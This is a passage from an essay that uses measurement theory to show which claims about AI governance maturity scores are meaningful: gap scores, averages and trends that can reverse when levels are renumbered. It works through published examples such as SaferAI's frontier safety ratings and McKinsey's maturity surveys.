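# Adding, averaging and subtracting AI governance maturity scores: what measurement theory permits

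## How maturity scores are made, and what their numbers can mean

An AI governance maturity model is a scheme for rating how far an organisation has developed its practices for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The scheme lists practices, such as testing a system for bias or keeping a log of incidents, and describes an ordered set of maturity levels against which an assessor judges each practice. The levels typically run from absent or improvised to routine, monitored and continually improved, and each has a number, often from 1 to 5. An item is a single practice or criterion that receives a level. A domain is a group of items that appear together in the results, such as risk assessment or accountability.

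Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, trace the use of maturity models in technology management to the 1980s, with forerunners in the 1960s, and count the Capability Maturity Model for software among the best known. Companies use such models to assess themselves and plan improvements, and outsiders such as investors can use them to compare companies.

Once the levels have numbers, people subtract an organisation's current level from its target level and call the difference a gap score. They also add or average item ratings into a composite score for a domain or a whole company, and plot the results year by year. We need to know which of these results are true or false of the organisation, and which would change if someone numbered the same levels differently.

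### From evidence to dashboard

The model by Dotan and colleagues is a convenient example because they published every step and scored two real companies with it. It is an early academic model, which they describe as a foundation for later work. They based it on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of recommendations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The recommendations fall under four headings, which Dotan and colleagues call pillars: MAP (learning about risks and opportunities), MEASURE (measuring risks and impacts), MANAGE (acting to reduce the risks) and GOVERN (organising the work across the company). NIST did not include maturity levels in the framework, and the model was meant to supply them.

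The items are 60 statements in 9 topics, although the printed questionnaire lists only 59. Every statement is in the first person plural and describes an action that somebody could check. For example, one statement under "Measuring risk" is that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias and fairness issues in the AI system. General claims such as "our AI systems are fair" are deliberately excluded. An assessor in a hurry can score the nine topics instead of the individual statements. A company with several AI systems can score each one separately or score the organisation as a whole. The assessor leaves out statements about stages that a system has not reached yet, such as monitoring after release.

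Next comes the judgement. The assessor gathers evidence, which may be company documents, first-hand knowledge of how people work, or signs that nobody does the thing at all, and then grades the practice low, medium or high on three metrics:

- coverage, meaning how much of what NIST recommends on the topic the company does;
- robustness, meaning how far the work is regular, systematic, adaptive, well resourced, in trained hands and connected to the rest of the business;
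- input diversity, meaning how many kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute to it.

A points rule turns the three grades into a score from 1 to 5. Three highs make a 5, three lows make a 1, and one grade of each kind makes a 3. The assessor writes the evidence and the reasoning next to the score. Dotan and colleagues expect different assessors to reach different scores, and they regard that subjectivity as a feature of the exercise.

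Their worked example scores two companies on the "Measuring risk" topic, each from a single public document. OpenAI's "Our approach to AI safety", from April 2023, runs to about 1,200 words. It covers performance and privacy but leaves out fairness and intellectual property, gives little detail about how the work gets done, and mentions user feedback only in passing. It received three low ratings and a score of 1. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test received a score of 3. They cover most of the risk areas (high), set out processes in detail without showing that staff carry them out (medium), and include no direct engagement with test takers or universities (low). Each score reflects only what one document shows. OpenAI published a much more detailed 27-page plan in December 2023, though only for catastrophic risks, and an assessor with more of the company's files might well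 have scored it differently.

Each pillar's score, such as the one for MAP, is the average of the scores for its statements. The four averages go on a radar chart, which has one axis per pillar running out from a common centre and lines joining the scores into a polygon. A company can also group the statements by subject (fairness, privacy, security) and average the scores in each group. Dotan and colleagues suggest interpreting the shape of the polygon. For instance, a company that is strong on GOVERN and weak on everything else may be writing policies that it does not implement. They also suggest comparing polygons over time to track progress.

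Their model has no target level, but a more recent method does. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) adapts audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, to AI that controls physical machines. It breaks the standard into 159 audit questions. For each question, the assessor gives five scores from 0 to 4, for traceability, operationalization, monitoring, improvement and integration across the layers of the system. A set of 17 rules converts the five scores into one of five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed or Optimized. Software then looks up a target level, which is higher where a failure could do more physical harm, and records the gap between the two levels.

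Surve and colleagues applied the method to the public record of the 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian still underneath it. The question about the company's communication got scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which put it at the level Initial. They also ran all 159 questions on an invented robot maker, Meridian Robotics, and reported mean scores of 2.78 for traceability and 1.65 for cross-layer integration. The process therefore starts with an auditor's note about a document and ends with a number given to two decimal places. Surve and colleagues note that the software gives the same output for the same input, but that this is no evidence that two auditors would enter the same input.

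### New models in 2026

Models of this kind kept appearing throughout 2026, many of them for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In August, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) noted in *The CASE Framework* that several maturity models for agents already existed, and added one with five levels. In October, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) included a table that sorts existing models by what each one assesses. Its own model rates 40 capabilities of an agent from 0 to 3 and places the agent on one of eight levels.

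There are many other maturity scales. *CAGE-1* (July 2026) has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, for AI agents run by companies. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) has six levels for how well an enterprise has settled who or what may take which decisions. Its author offers them as a practical tool and disclaims any empirical validation. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026), a review of systems that look up documents before they answer, includes a five-level governance table.

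The bottom level is 0 in some of these models and 1 in others, and the top is 3, 4, 5 or 7. The designers of each model chose these numbers rather than discovering them by studying organisations. Even so, Telukunta and colleagues report that earlier models average their process scores. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), an organisation reaches a level only by passing the threshold on every indicator, which requires no averaging, yet the results include a chart of the mean maturity level over 1,000 simulated runs.

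### Scales as maps from things to numbers

Whether a mean of 2.78 describes anything depends on what the numbers stand for. The main theory of this, representational measurement theory, treats measurement as a map from things to numbers that preserves observable relations among the things. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains it with rigid rods. We can compare the lengths of two rods by laying them side by side with their left ends together and looking at their right ends. We then give each rod x a number M(x), so that M(x) ≥ M(y) exactly when x is not shorter than y. Anyone can now find the longer rod by comparing numbers. We can also lay rods x and y end to end and find a third rod that matches the pair in length. We can choose the numbers so that the third rod's number equals M(x) + M(y), and addition then corresponds to laying rods end to end.

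*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) made the idea precise. An empirical relational system is a set of identifiable things, such as weights, persons or sounds, together with relations among them. A numerical relational system is a set of numbers with relations such as "greater than". A scale consists of an empirical system, a numerical system, and a function that assigns numbers to the things while preserving the relations. Such a function, called a homomorphism, may give two things the same number, as it must for two rods of equal length.

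Such a function does not always exist. A representation theorem gives the conditions on the observed relations under which it does. For a simple order among finitely many organisations the conditions are short enough to prove here. Write a ≽ b for "a's practice is at least as developed as b's". Numbers that match this order exist exactly when two things hold:

- any two organisations are comparable, so that a ≽ b or b ≽ a or both;
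- the comparisons chain, so that a ≽ b and b ≽ c together give a ≽ c.

Numbers on a line have both properties, so no set of numbers can match an order that lacks either one. The two properties are also enough to guarantee that matching numbers exist. We can number each organisation by counting the organisations, itself included, that it is at least level with. If a ≽ b, then a is also at least level with everything that b is at least level with, so a's count is at least as large as b's. If a ≽ b fails, then b ≽ a must hold, and b's count includes everything in a's count. It also includes b itself, which a's count lacks, so b has the larger number.

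But the counts are only one of many assignments of numbers that match the order. Squaring them, or replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 10, would match it just as well. A uniqueness theorem specifies which other assignments would work. Suppes and Zinnes call a change from one such assignment to another an admissible transformation, or, more plainly for level numbers, an admissible recoding. When only order must be preserved, the theorem is that a recoding is admissible if and only if it is strictly increasing.

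According to Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, these two questions were at first studied separately. Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell worked out when numerical representation is possible, but neglected how different representations of the same thing relate to each other. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens studied the transformations that relate them, but neglected the conditions that make representation possible. The mature theory, which owes much to Suppes, covers both questions. Its standard treatise is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, which Krantz and colleagues began publishing in 1971.

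The familiar types of scale come from Stevens, who set them out in 1946. Each type is defined by the recodings it allows.

| Scale | Recodings it allows | Example | What every recoding preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any that keep different classes different | country of residence | same or different |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing one | sweetness classes of wine | order |
| Interval | x becomes αx + β, with α > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | order, and ratios of differences |
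| Ratio | x becomes αx, with α > 0 | length, mass | order, and ratios of the values themselves |

The fewer recodings a scale allows, the more information its numbers contain. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales*, point out that the rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C, and that the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

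### Testing statements about ratings

A statement that involves a scale is meaningful if its truth does not change under any recoding the scale allows. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, quotes this definition from the mathematician Fred Roberts, who traced it to Suppes in 1959 and to Suppes and Zinnes. Suppes and Zinnes point out that it is unclear what it means to say Stendhal weighed 150 on 2 September 1839 without giving a unit, whereas saying that the ratio of his weight to Jane Austen's was 1.42 on some date has a clear meaning in any unit.

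In measurement theory, a statement is meaningless if it is true or false depending on which of several equally good sets of numbers people use. A meaningful statement can still be false. Ferrante and colleagues note that "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. Statisticians have long disputed whether meaningfulness should restrict the calculations people run, but the definition itself applies only to the conclusions they state.

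In this example, an assessor rates two organisations, A and B, on one item, the regular evaluation of bias, in 2025 and again in 2026. The table shows these four judgements under three ways of numbering the same five levels.

| Numbers for the five levels | A in 2025 | A in 2026 | B in 2025 | B in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

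Someone could defend the numbering in the bottom row, even if it looks contrived, by arguing that the biggest step is from doing nothing to doing something and that the rest is refinement.

For 2026, "A is above B" is true in every row (4 against 2, 3 against 1, 7 against 5). A strictly increasing recoding never changes which of two scores is higher, so the statement is meaningful even on an ordinal scale.

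"A improved more than B", however, is meaningless on an ordinal scale, because whether it is true depends on how the levels are numbered. In the usual numbering A gained 2 and B gained 1, and starting the count at zero leaves both gains unchanged because the shift cancels out in subtraction. In the bottom row A still gained 2 but B gained 4, so the sentence is false. The sentence needs an interval scale, which would not allow the bottom row's recoding. Every recoding allowed on an interval scale multiplies both gains by the same α, so A's would stay larger. No recoding changes the fact that A crossed two level boundaries and B crossed one, but that count depends on the rubric as much as on the organisations. If the rubric's author had split the lowest level in two, B might have crossed two boundaries as well.

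"A is twice as mature as B" is true only in the top row, where A has 4 and B has 2. If the levels are numbered from zero, A is three times as mature, and in the bottom row it is 1.4 times as mature. Even an interval scale would not support the claim, because it permits a shift from "1 to 5" to "0 to 4", which changes the ratio. The claim needs a ratio scale, whose zero marks a real absence of maturity. Level 0 of *CAGE-1* does not meet this requirement, because it covers behaviour that is absent, unknown or unmanaged. An organisation could be placed there because the assessor does not know its practice, even if that practice is quite mature.

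### Why level descriptions give an order and no unit

The arithmetic we can do on maturity scores depends on which row of the scale table the levels belong to, and we can judge that from how the levels are worded. In *Engineering the RAG Stack*, level 1 means ad hoc policies, level 2 documented procedures, level 3 standardized processes and level 4 quantified governance. In *CAGE-1*, a behaviour is documented at level 2, enforced by software at level 3, and also monitored and backed by evidence at level 4. A reader can tell which description is the higher one, partly because it often contains the lower one and adds to it.

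Level names such as "ad hoc", "documented" and "measured" do not specify how much each step up adds, or how to measure it. Going from ad hoc to documented might take one person a few weeks of writing, while going from standardized to quantified might take a year of building monitoring tools, or much less in a company that already has them. Effort is also only one possible measure. An insurer may care about how many incidents a step prevents, and an auditor about how much easier it makes the next inspection. There is no reason to expect these measures to agree on which step is largest.

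For scores to have a unit, equal steps between the numbers must correspond to something observable. For length, this is laying rods end to end. For pitch, Suppes and Zinnes use a listener's judgements of whether the difference between sounds a and b is at most as large as the difference between c and d. Maturity rubrics include nothing of either kind. There is no known way to combine two documented procedures into a measured one, and assessors pick a level without having to judge whether the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the step from 3 to 4.

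European rules sort sparkling wine into sweetness classes, which Ferrante and colleagues use as their example of an ordinal scale. "Extra dry" runs from 12 to 17 grams of sugar per litre, "sec" from 17 to 32, and "demi-sec" from 32 to 50. Numbering these classes 1, 2 and 3 hides the fact that the first is 5 grams wide and the last is 18. Anyone can recover that information by measuring the sugar, but maturity has no accepted underlying quantity to measure. School grades are more like maturity scores in this respect. Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023), in *Towards Ordinal Data Science*, ask whether the difference between "very good" and "good" in the German system equals the difference between "sufficient" and "fail", and there is no obvious way to find out.

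Stumme and colleagues note that when people order things by number, they also assume that any two of them can be compared. This is one of the two conditions in the representation theorem, and maturity rubrics do not always meet it. A startup that gave feedback to Dotan and colleagues was running AI ethics processes without having written them into company-wide policy, and worried that the missing policy would overshadow the actual work. A scale that puts "documented" below "enforced" has no natural level for such a company, so the assessor can place it only by convention.

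The 1 to 5 scores of Dotan and colleagues contain similar conventions. A practice with medium grades on all three metrics gets a 3, while one with one high and two low grades gets a 2, even though it is better on one metric. Ranking the second practice lower is reasonable, but the ranking comes from the scoring rule, not from an observation that the first practice is more mature.

Some levels are defined without any observed examples. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses respondents' accounts to define five levels of how well an organisation sustains its workers' skills. No respondent described an organisation at level 4 or 5. The paper includes those levels as an endpoint that the responses pointed towards, and it calls all its levels analytical categories rather than maturity stages. The order of levels 4 and 5 is therefore based only on how they are worded.

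These are reasons to check the order in a particular rubric before relying on it. I expect the order to hold for most organisations in most rubrics, and it is still the best-supported property of the numbers.

 Until somebody produces evidence about the spacing, the ratings on a single item are ordinal.

### Whether a 3 on one item equals a 3 on another

So far every comparison has been within one item. Dashboards routinely compare levels across items, which also assumes that the levels are commensurable, meaning that a 3 on one item counts as the same standing as a 3 on another. Levels can be ordered within each item without being commensurable between items. Hotel stars and restaurant stars are each ordered, for example, but three stars for a hotel need not match three stars for a restaurant.

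Suppose A has a 3 on bias evaluation and a 2 on incident logging, and somebody concludes that A is better at evaluating bias than at logging incidents. If the levels are commensurable, any recoding must apply to both items at once, so the 3 stays above the 2. If they are not, each item can be recoded separately, as long as its own levels stay in order. We could then keep the bias levels at 1 to 5 and renumber the logging levels 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. A would have 3 for bias and 20 for logging, which reverses the conclusion and shows that it was meaningless. "A is above B on bias evaluation" stays true under either kind of recoding, because both ratings come from the same item and change together.

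The level 2 row in *Engineering the RAG Stack* lists documented procedures, basic automation of monitoring and partial legal compliance. Each is plausibly the second step in its own column, but they share a row because every column needed a level 2 entry, and that does not put them on a common scale. A company facing a regulator would probably consider partial compliance a worse standing than basic automation.

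Dotan and colleagues have a stronger case than most for comparing scores across subjects, because they use the same three metrics for every statement. A 5 always means high coverage, high robustness and high input diversity, which is a good reason to treat a 5 on privacy and a 5 on security as equal. The case is weaker in the middle of the scale, where a 3 can come from two highs and a low or from three mediums. A company may get a 3 on fairness for thorough work done without consulting anyone, and a 3 on security for work that is medium on all three metrics. What counts as "high" also depends on the subject. Consulting civil society groups is much more obviously part of choosing a fairness metric than of testing a system against intruders.

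The shape of a radar chart consists entirely of comparisons between domains. Reading a high GOVERN score and low scores elsewhere as a sign of policies without practice assumes that GOVERN levels and MANAGE levels are comparable. If the model's levels were easier to reach for policy items than for the rest, every company would show this pattern, even those that follow their policies. Advice to fix the weakest item first also assumes that levels are comparable across items. Telukunta and colleagues give the weakest layer the most weight in their index so that strength in one layer cannot hide weakness in another, but finding the weakest layer already requires comparing the levels of different layers.

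## Gap scores and changes over time

If a company is at level 2 on incident logging and aims for level 4, it is below its target however the levels are numbered. The sign of a gap score on a single item is therefore meaningful.

The size of a gap depends on how the levels are numbered. A gap of two levels is 2 if the levels run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 if they run 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. That recoding only changes the unit and would mislead nobody. But people compute gaps mainly to compare them, and other recodings can change which of two gaps is larger.

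### The containment rule

Some comparisons of gaps hold under every recoding. The gap from level 1 to level 4 is always larger than the gap from level 2 to level 3, because an organisation that climbs from 1 to 4 passes through 2 and 3 on the way. In general, the gap from a to b is larger than the gap from c to d under every recoding exactly when the range from a to b contains the range from c to d and the two ranges differ.

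To prove this, take any strictly increasing recoding f and write s₁ for the step f(2) − f(1), s₂ for f(3) − f(2), and so on. Every step is positive but can otherwise be any size. A gap is the sum of the steps inside its range.

- If the first range contains the second, the first sum has every step that the second has, plus at least one more. It is larger whatever the sizes.
- If the first range does not contain the second, some step lies in the second range and outside the first. Make that step 100 and every other step 1. On a five-level scale the second gap is now at least 100 and the first is at most 3.

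When neither range contains the other, each has a step that the other lacks, so we can make either gap the larger one by renumbering the levels. For example, in the usual numbering, the gap from level 1 to level 3 is 2 and the gap from level 4 to level 5 is 1. If we recode the five levels as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the gaps become 2 and 6. Someone who thinks the top level requires far more than the other levels put together would find the second numbering more natural.

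The rule also explains why the ratings could not show whether A, which rose from 2 to 4 on bias evaluation, improved more than B, which rose from 1 to 2. The two ranges meet at level 2 but do not overlap.

Five levels allow ten different upward gaps, which make 45 pairs. The rule gives an answer for the 25 pairs in which one gap contains the other. In another ten, the two gaps are equal under the usual numbering, as with 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. In the last ten, one gap is larger under the usual numbering, but the other would be larger under a different numbering.

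Statements about the share of a gap that an organisation has closed are even weaker. A company that has moved from level 1 to level 3, with a target of level 5, seems to have closed half the gap. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 instead, the same company would have covered 2 of 9 points, or 22%.

### Ranking the work and adding it up

Many gap analyses end in a list of things to fix, with the largest gap first. This ranking compares gaps on different items, so the containment rule can help only if the items' levels are commensurable. If they aren't, we can stretch the spacing between one item's levels without changing the others, and the only comparison that still holds is that an item with a gap has a larger gap than an item with none.

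If the levels are commensurable and every item has the same target, a list sorted by gap size is sound, because all the ranges end at the same point and the longer of any two always contains the shorter. But the subtraction adds nothing, because sorting by current level, lowest first, gives the same list.

Gap scores add information only when targets differ, which is also when their order can depend on how the levels are numbered. Under a scheme like that of Surve and colleagues, where targets rise with the potential for physical harm, ranking by gap size puts an item at level 1 with a target of 3 (a gap of 2) above an item at level 4 with a target of 5 (a gap of 1), even though the second item has the higher target because people could get hurt. A safety team might reasonably want the opposite order. It would do better to sort by the consequences of failure first and to show the current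 and target levels side by side.

Totals of gaps across items or domains follow a similar rule. For each step of the scale, count the items whose gap includes that step. One organisation's total is higher than another's under every common recoding exactly when its count is at least as high for every step and higher for at least one. Suppose company X has three items at level 1 with a target of 2, and company Y has one item at level 3 with a target of 5. X's total is 3 and Y's is 2, but if the levels are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, X's total is still 3 and Y's is 7.

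A company that tracks its own total gap over time can run into the same problem. Suppose logging and bias evaluation both have a target of 4. In the first year logging is at 1 and bias evaluation is at 4, so the total gap is 3. A year later both are at 3 and the total is 2, which appears to be an improvement. If the five levels were instead numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, the total would have risen from 9 to 14. When targets stay the same and no rating falls, the total can only fall or stay the same under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. When some ratings rise and others fall, the change in the total may only reflect the relative sizes that the numbering gives those rises and falls, which nobody chose deliberately.

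### SaferAI's gaps in percentage points

The best published case to test is an assessment by SaferAI, an organisation that rates the risk management of AI companies. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Each criterion gets one of seven scores:

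| Score | Meaning, in short |
|---|---|
| 0% | not mentioned |
| 10% | barely acknowledged |
| 25% | partially addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | addressed excellently and comprehensively |
| 100% | fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

Weighted averages of these scores give a result for each dimension and each company. Overall results run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues then build a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combining these with the same weights. The overall ceiling, 54%, is what a company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion. They subtract the median from the ceiling for each dimension and conclude that the gap is largest for risk governance.

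The percentages do not supply the unit that ordinary maturity levels lack, because assessors arrive at 25% or 50% by choosing the verbal description that fits best, not by counting anything. A difference of 55 percentage points is therefore unlike a difference in vote shares, which are percentages of the votes cast. Each criterion has a checklist of elements, and a score equal to the share of elements present would at least be based on a count, though it would depend on how finely the checklist is divided.

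Stelling and colleagues deliberately put the levels closer together at the ends of the scale because telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling mid-range cases apart. That is a good reason to have more levels near the ends, but it doesn't show that the steps there are smaller. On their scale, going from no mention to a bare mention is worth 10 points and going from "partially" to "moderately" addressed is worth 25, yet an observer could easily think the first move matters more.

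The scale is therefore ordinal, as far as the evidence goes. Because the paper includes every company's score on every criterion, we can renumber the levels and see how that affects the gaps. The last column below spaces the seven levels equally between 0 and 100.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Published gap | Gap with equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 | 49 |
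| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 | 32 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 | 25 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 | 19 |

(The criterion scores and weights actually give risk treatment a ceiling of about 57% on the original labels, a little above the printed 54%. The order of the gaps is the same either way.)

All four gaps keep their sign under any recoding, even if we recode each criterion separately, because the ceiling takes the best score on each criterion and no company can be above it. The sizes of the gaps do change. Risk treatment and risk identification are 2 points apart on the published labels and 7 points apart with equal spacing, while the overall ceiling falls from three times the median to about two and a half times.

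Strictly, the claim that "the gap is largest for risk governance" fails, because renumbering the scale can reverse it. Only one of the 65 criteria, how often a company evaluates its models, has a company at 100%. It belongs to risk treatment and carries about 5% of that dimension's weight. Changing the top label from 100 to 600 therefore raises the risk treatment ceiling by 25 points and leaves the medians and the other ceilings unchanged. Risk treatment then has a gap of 58, against 55 for governance. But this numbering makes the last step, from excellent to exemplary, worth more than five times all the other steps combined, which would be hard to defend. The ranking of governance at the top looks robust to sensible numberings, and a reader can reasonably rely on it more than on the figure of 55.

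SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and this involvement deserves more attention here than the spacing. G42 scores 90% for having a management-level risk committee, while the next-highest company scores 25%. Without G42, the governance ceiling would be roughly 6 points lower.

Stelling and colleagues also infer from the gaps that governance may have an adoption problem, since good practices exist but few companies use them, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, since the methods may not exist yet. This reading can be supported without subtracting scores. On each of the 20 governance criteria, at least one company scores 50% or more. On 5 of the 15 criteria for risk analysis and evaluation, no company scores above 10%. Both findings depend only on the order of the levels, and they show more clearly than the gaps what companies could and could not copy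 from each other.

### Subtracting one scale from another

The gaps discussed so far compare scores on the same scale, but *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) compares scores on different scales. The index measures how far a firm has put AI to use, and is meant to convert the remaining distance into dollars for investors. It scores a firm on six dimensions, such as data infrastructure and the share of decisions that are automated. Governance is only part of one dimension. Each dimension has descriptions for scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and assessors use the even numbers for firms that fall in between. The firm's overall score is the unweighted average of the six.

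The odd numbers serve only to leave room for in-between cases. They double every difference compared with a 1 to 5 scale, so equal differences stay equal. It is easier to check here than in most rubrics whether the anchors are equally spaced, because several have percentages attached. On employee use of AI, a firm scores 1 if fewer than 5% use any AI tool, 3 at 10–20%, 7 at 50–70% and 9 above 70%. On revenue from AI products, it scores 1 for none, 3 for less than 5%, 7 for 20–40% and 9 for more than 40%. Moving from 1 to 3 on revenue can therefore take a fraction of a percentage point, while moving from 3 to 7 takes at least 15 points. An analyst who knows these shares would lose information by converting them into anchors.

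The gap is an industry ceiling minus the firm's score. Barr calculates the ceiling from six other dimensions, including how much of the industry's work consists of cognitive tasks and how tightly regulators limit AI. Barr takes a weighted geometric mean of these, reduces it where regulation forbids certain uses, and then raises it as AI models improve. The ceiling and the firm's score both run from roughly 0 to 10, but there is no basis for treating a 5 on one as equal to a 5 on the other. The ceiling for investment banking is 10.39, so a bank with a perfect 10 on every dimension would still have a gap.

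With this way of calculating gaps, even the sign can depend on how the anchors are numbered. The ceiling for construction firms is about 4.6 at early 2026 capability levels. A builder at the middle anchor on all six dimensions scores 5, which is already past the ceiling, so the later calculations treat its gap as zero. Numbering the same anchors 1 to 5 gives the builder a score of 3 and a gap of 1.6. Even an interval scale allows this renumbering.

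Comparisons within one industry are safer. JPMorgan scores 8.22 and Zions, a regional bank, scores 3.80, against a shared ceiling of 9.38, so their gaps are 1.16 and 5.58. As with any common target, the order of the gaps depends only on the order of the scores. But the sizes of the gaps also matter, because the index uses them in a formula for the share of potential value that a firm could capture.

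Barr acknowledges that nobody has established whether independent assessors would agree on the scores, and presents the application to 14 companies as an illustration. The main supporting evidence is a rank correlation of 0.818, across ten firms, between their 2021 scores and the later change in their profit margins. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so squaring every firm's score would leave it unchanged. It therefore lends some support to the ranking of firms but none to the size of any gap.

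### Change over time

The simplest claim about change is that one organisation's score on one item rose or fell, without saying by how much. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues list the old and new wording and the criteria on which each change lowered the score. The score on each of those criteria falls under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, and a reader who disagrees can check the text.

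Surveys usually report an average instead. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) puts average maturity in responsible AI at 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. McKinsey, a management consultancy, has a commercial interest in the subject, and some respondents are responsible for the programmes in question. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same survey, level 1 means that an organisation has developed foundational practices, level 2 that it is integrating them, level 3 that all necessary practices are in place, and level 4 that a comprehensive and proactive programme is fully operational.

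If each organisation has a single level, the average could have risen by 0.3 because 30% of them moved up one level, because 10% moved from level 1 to level 4 while the rest didn't change, or because 45% moved up one level and 15% moved down one. These would be very different changes in responsible AI.

The average need not even have risen. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that about 36% of first-wave respondents were at level 2. For 2026, McKinsey reports that about a third of organisations were at level 3 or higher on three of the five dimensions. The shares below are invented, but they are consistent with the two published averages, the 36%, and a third of organisations at level 3 or higher in 2026.

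| Level | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 62% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% |
| Average, levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Average, levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

In this example most of the beginners caught up and most of the leaders fell back. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much a fully operational programme is worth compared with a half-integrated one, which is set implicitly by the numbers assigned to the levels. If the share of companies at or above each level had not fallen, and had risen for at least one level, the average would have risen under any recoding. I think this is more likely what happened in 2025, when many companies were building such programmes from a low base, but the two averages cannot show it.

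The two waves also differ in ways unrelated to recoding. The first surveyed more than 750 leaders on four dimensions, and the second surveyed about 500 organisations on five. The new dimension, governance of AI agents, is among the three weakest, so adding it probably held the average down.

Comparing changes between groups also requires evidence about the spacing between levels. Stanford HAI ranks regions by improvement and puts Latin America first, with a rise from 1.8 to 2.2, ahead of Asia-Pacific, which rose from 2.2 to 2.5. The accompanying chart labels these changes "pp", for percentage points, although they are differences between average levels. The containment rule does not support such a ranking, even where one region's range lies inside another's, because the rule applies to levels and not to averages. Two regions with the same average can have different averages after the levels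 are recoded. The Future of Life Institute's statement that the top companies in its safety index "widen the gap" also compares differences, so it needs the same evidence about spacing.

Gaps expressed as a percentage of an average are the least reliable, because they depend on how the levels are numbered. In the first wave, McKinsey placed India 23% above the global average, with a score of 2.5 against 2.0. The stated scale runs from 0 to 4, but there are only four levels, and their descriptions start at 1. If the levels were numbered 0 to 3, India would score 1.5 against 1.0, about 50% above average, without any change in the organisations.

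Surveys can show the whole distribution instead. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* includes results from a separate survey of 1,500 organisations with revenues of at least $500 million, conducted in early 2025 by Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture. Its charts show the percentage of organisations at each maturity score from 0 to 100 in both 2024 and 2025. One chart covers organisational measures, such as support from the chief executive, and the other covers technical safeguards, such as adversarial testing. The scores are composites, so the horizontal axis has problems of its own. But a reader can see where on the scale organisations improved and whether any part of the field declined, which a move from 2.0 to 2.3 conceals.

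## Averages, weights and overall grades

Composite scores are usually averages of item ratings, and comparing two averages means comparing the steps between levels, even though nobody subtracts anything.

Suppose an assessor rates three companies on the same ten items, each on a three-level scale. The distributions for companies A and B come from *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables* (Silber and Yalonetzky, 2021), which is about data such as people's ratings of their own health.

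| Company | Items at level 1 | Items at level 2 | Items at level 3 | Average with 1, 2, 3 | Average with 1, 4, 9 | Average with 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Companies A and B tie under the usual numbering, A leads under the second and B leads under the third. A has two more items than B at the top level and two more at the bottom, so it leads exactly when the step from level 2 to level 3 is larger than the step from level 1 to level 2. The usual numbering produces a tie because it makes the two steps equal. Company C has the highest average under all three numberings and would have it under any other numbering that keeps the levels in order.

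### When all items share one scale

If the levels are commensurable, the same recoding applies to every item. Company A's average is then at least as high as company B's under every recoding if and only if, for each level, A's share of items at or above that level is at least as large as B's. If A's share is also larger for one or more levels, A has distributional dominance over B, and its average is higher under every recoding.

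To prove this for five levels, write f(1) for the number given to level 1 and, as with the gaps, s₁, s₂ and so on for the steps between levels. An item's number is f(1) plus all the steps below its level, a decomposition that *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) uses in a similar proof. An item at level 3, for example, has the number f(1) + s₁ + s₂. When we average over all items, each step counts in proportion to the share of items that have climbed it:

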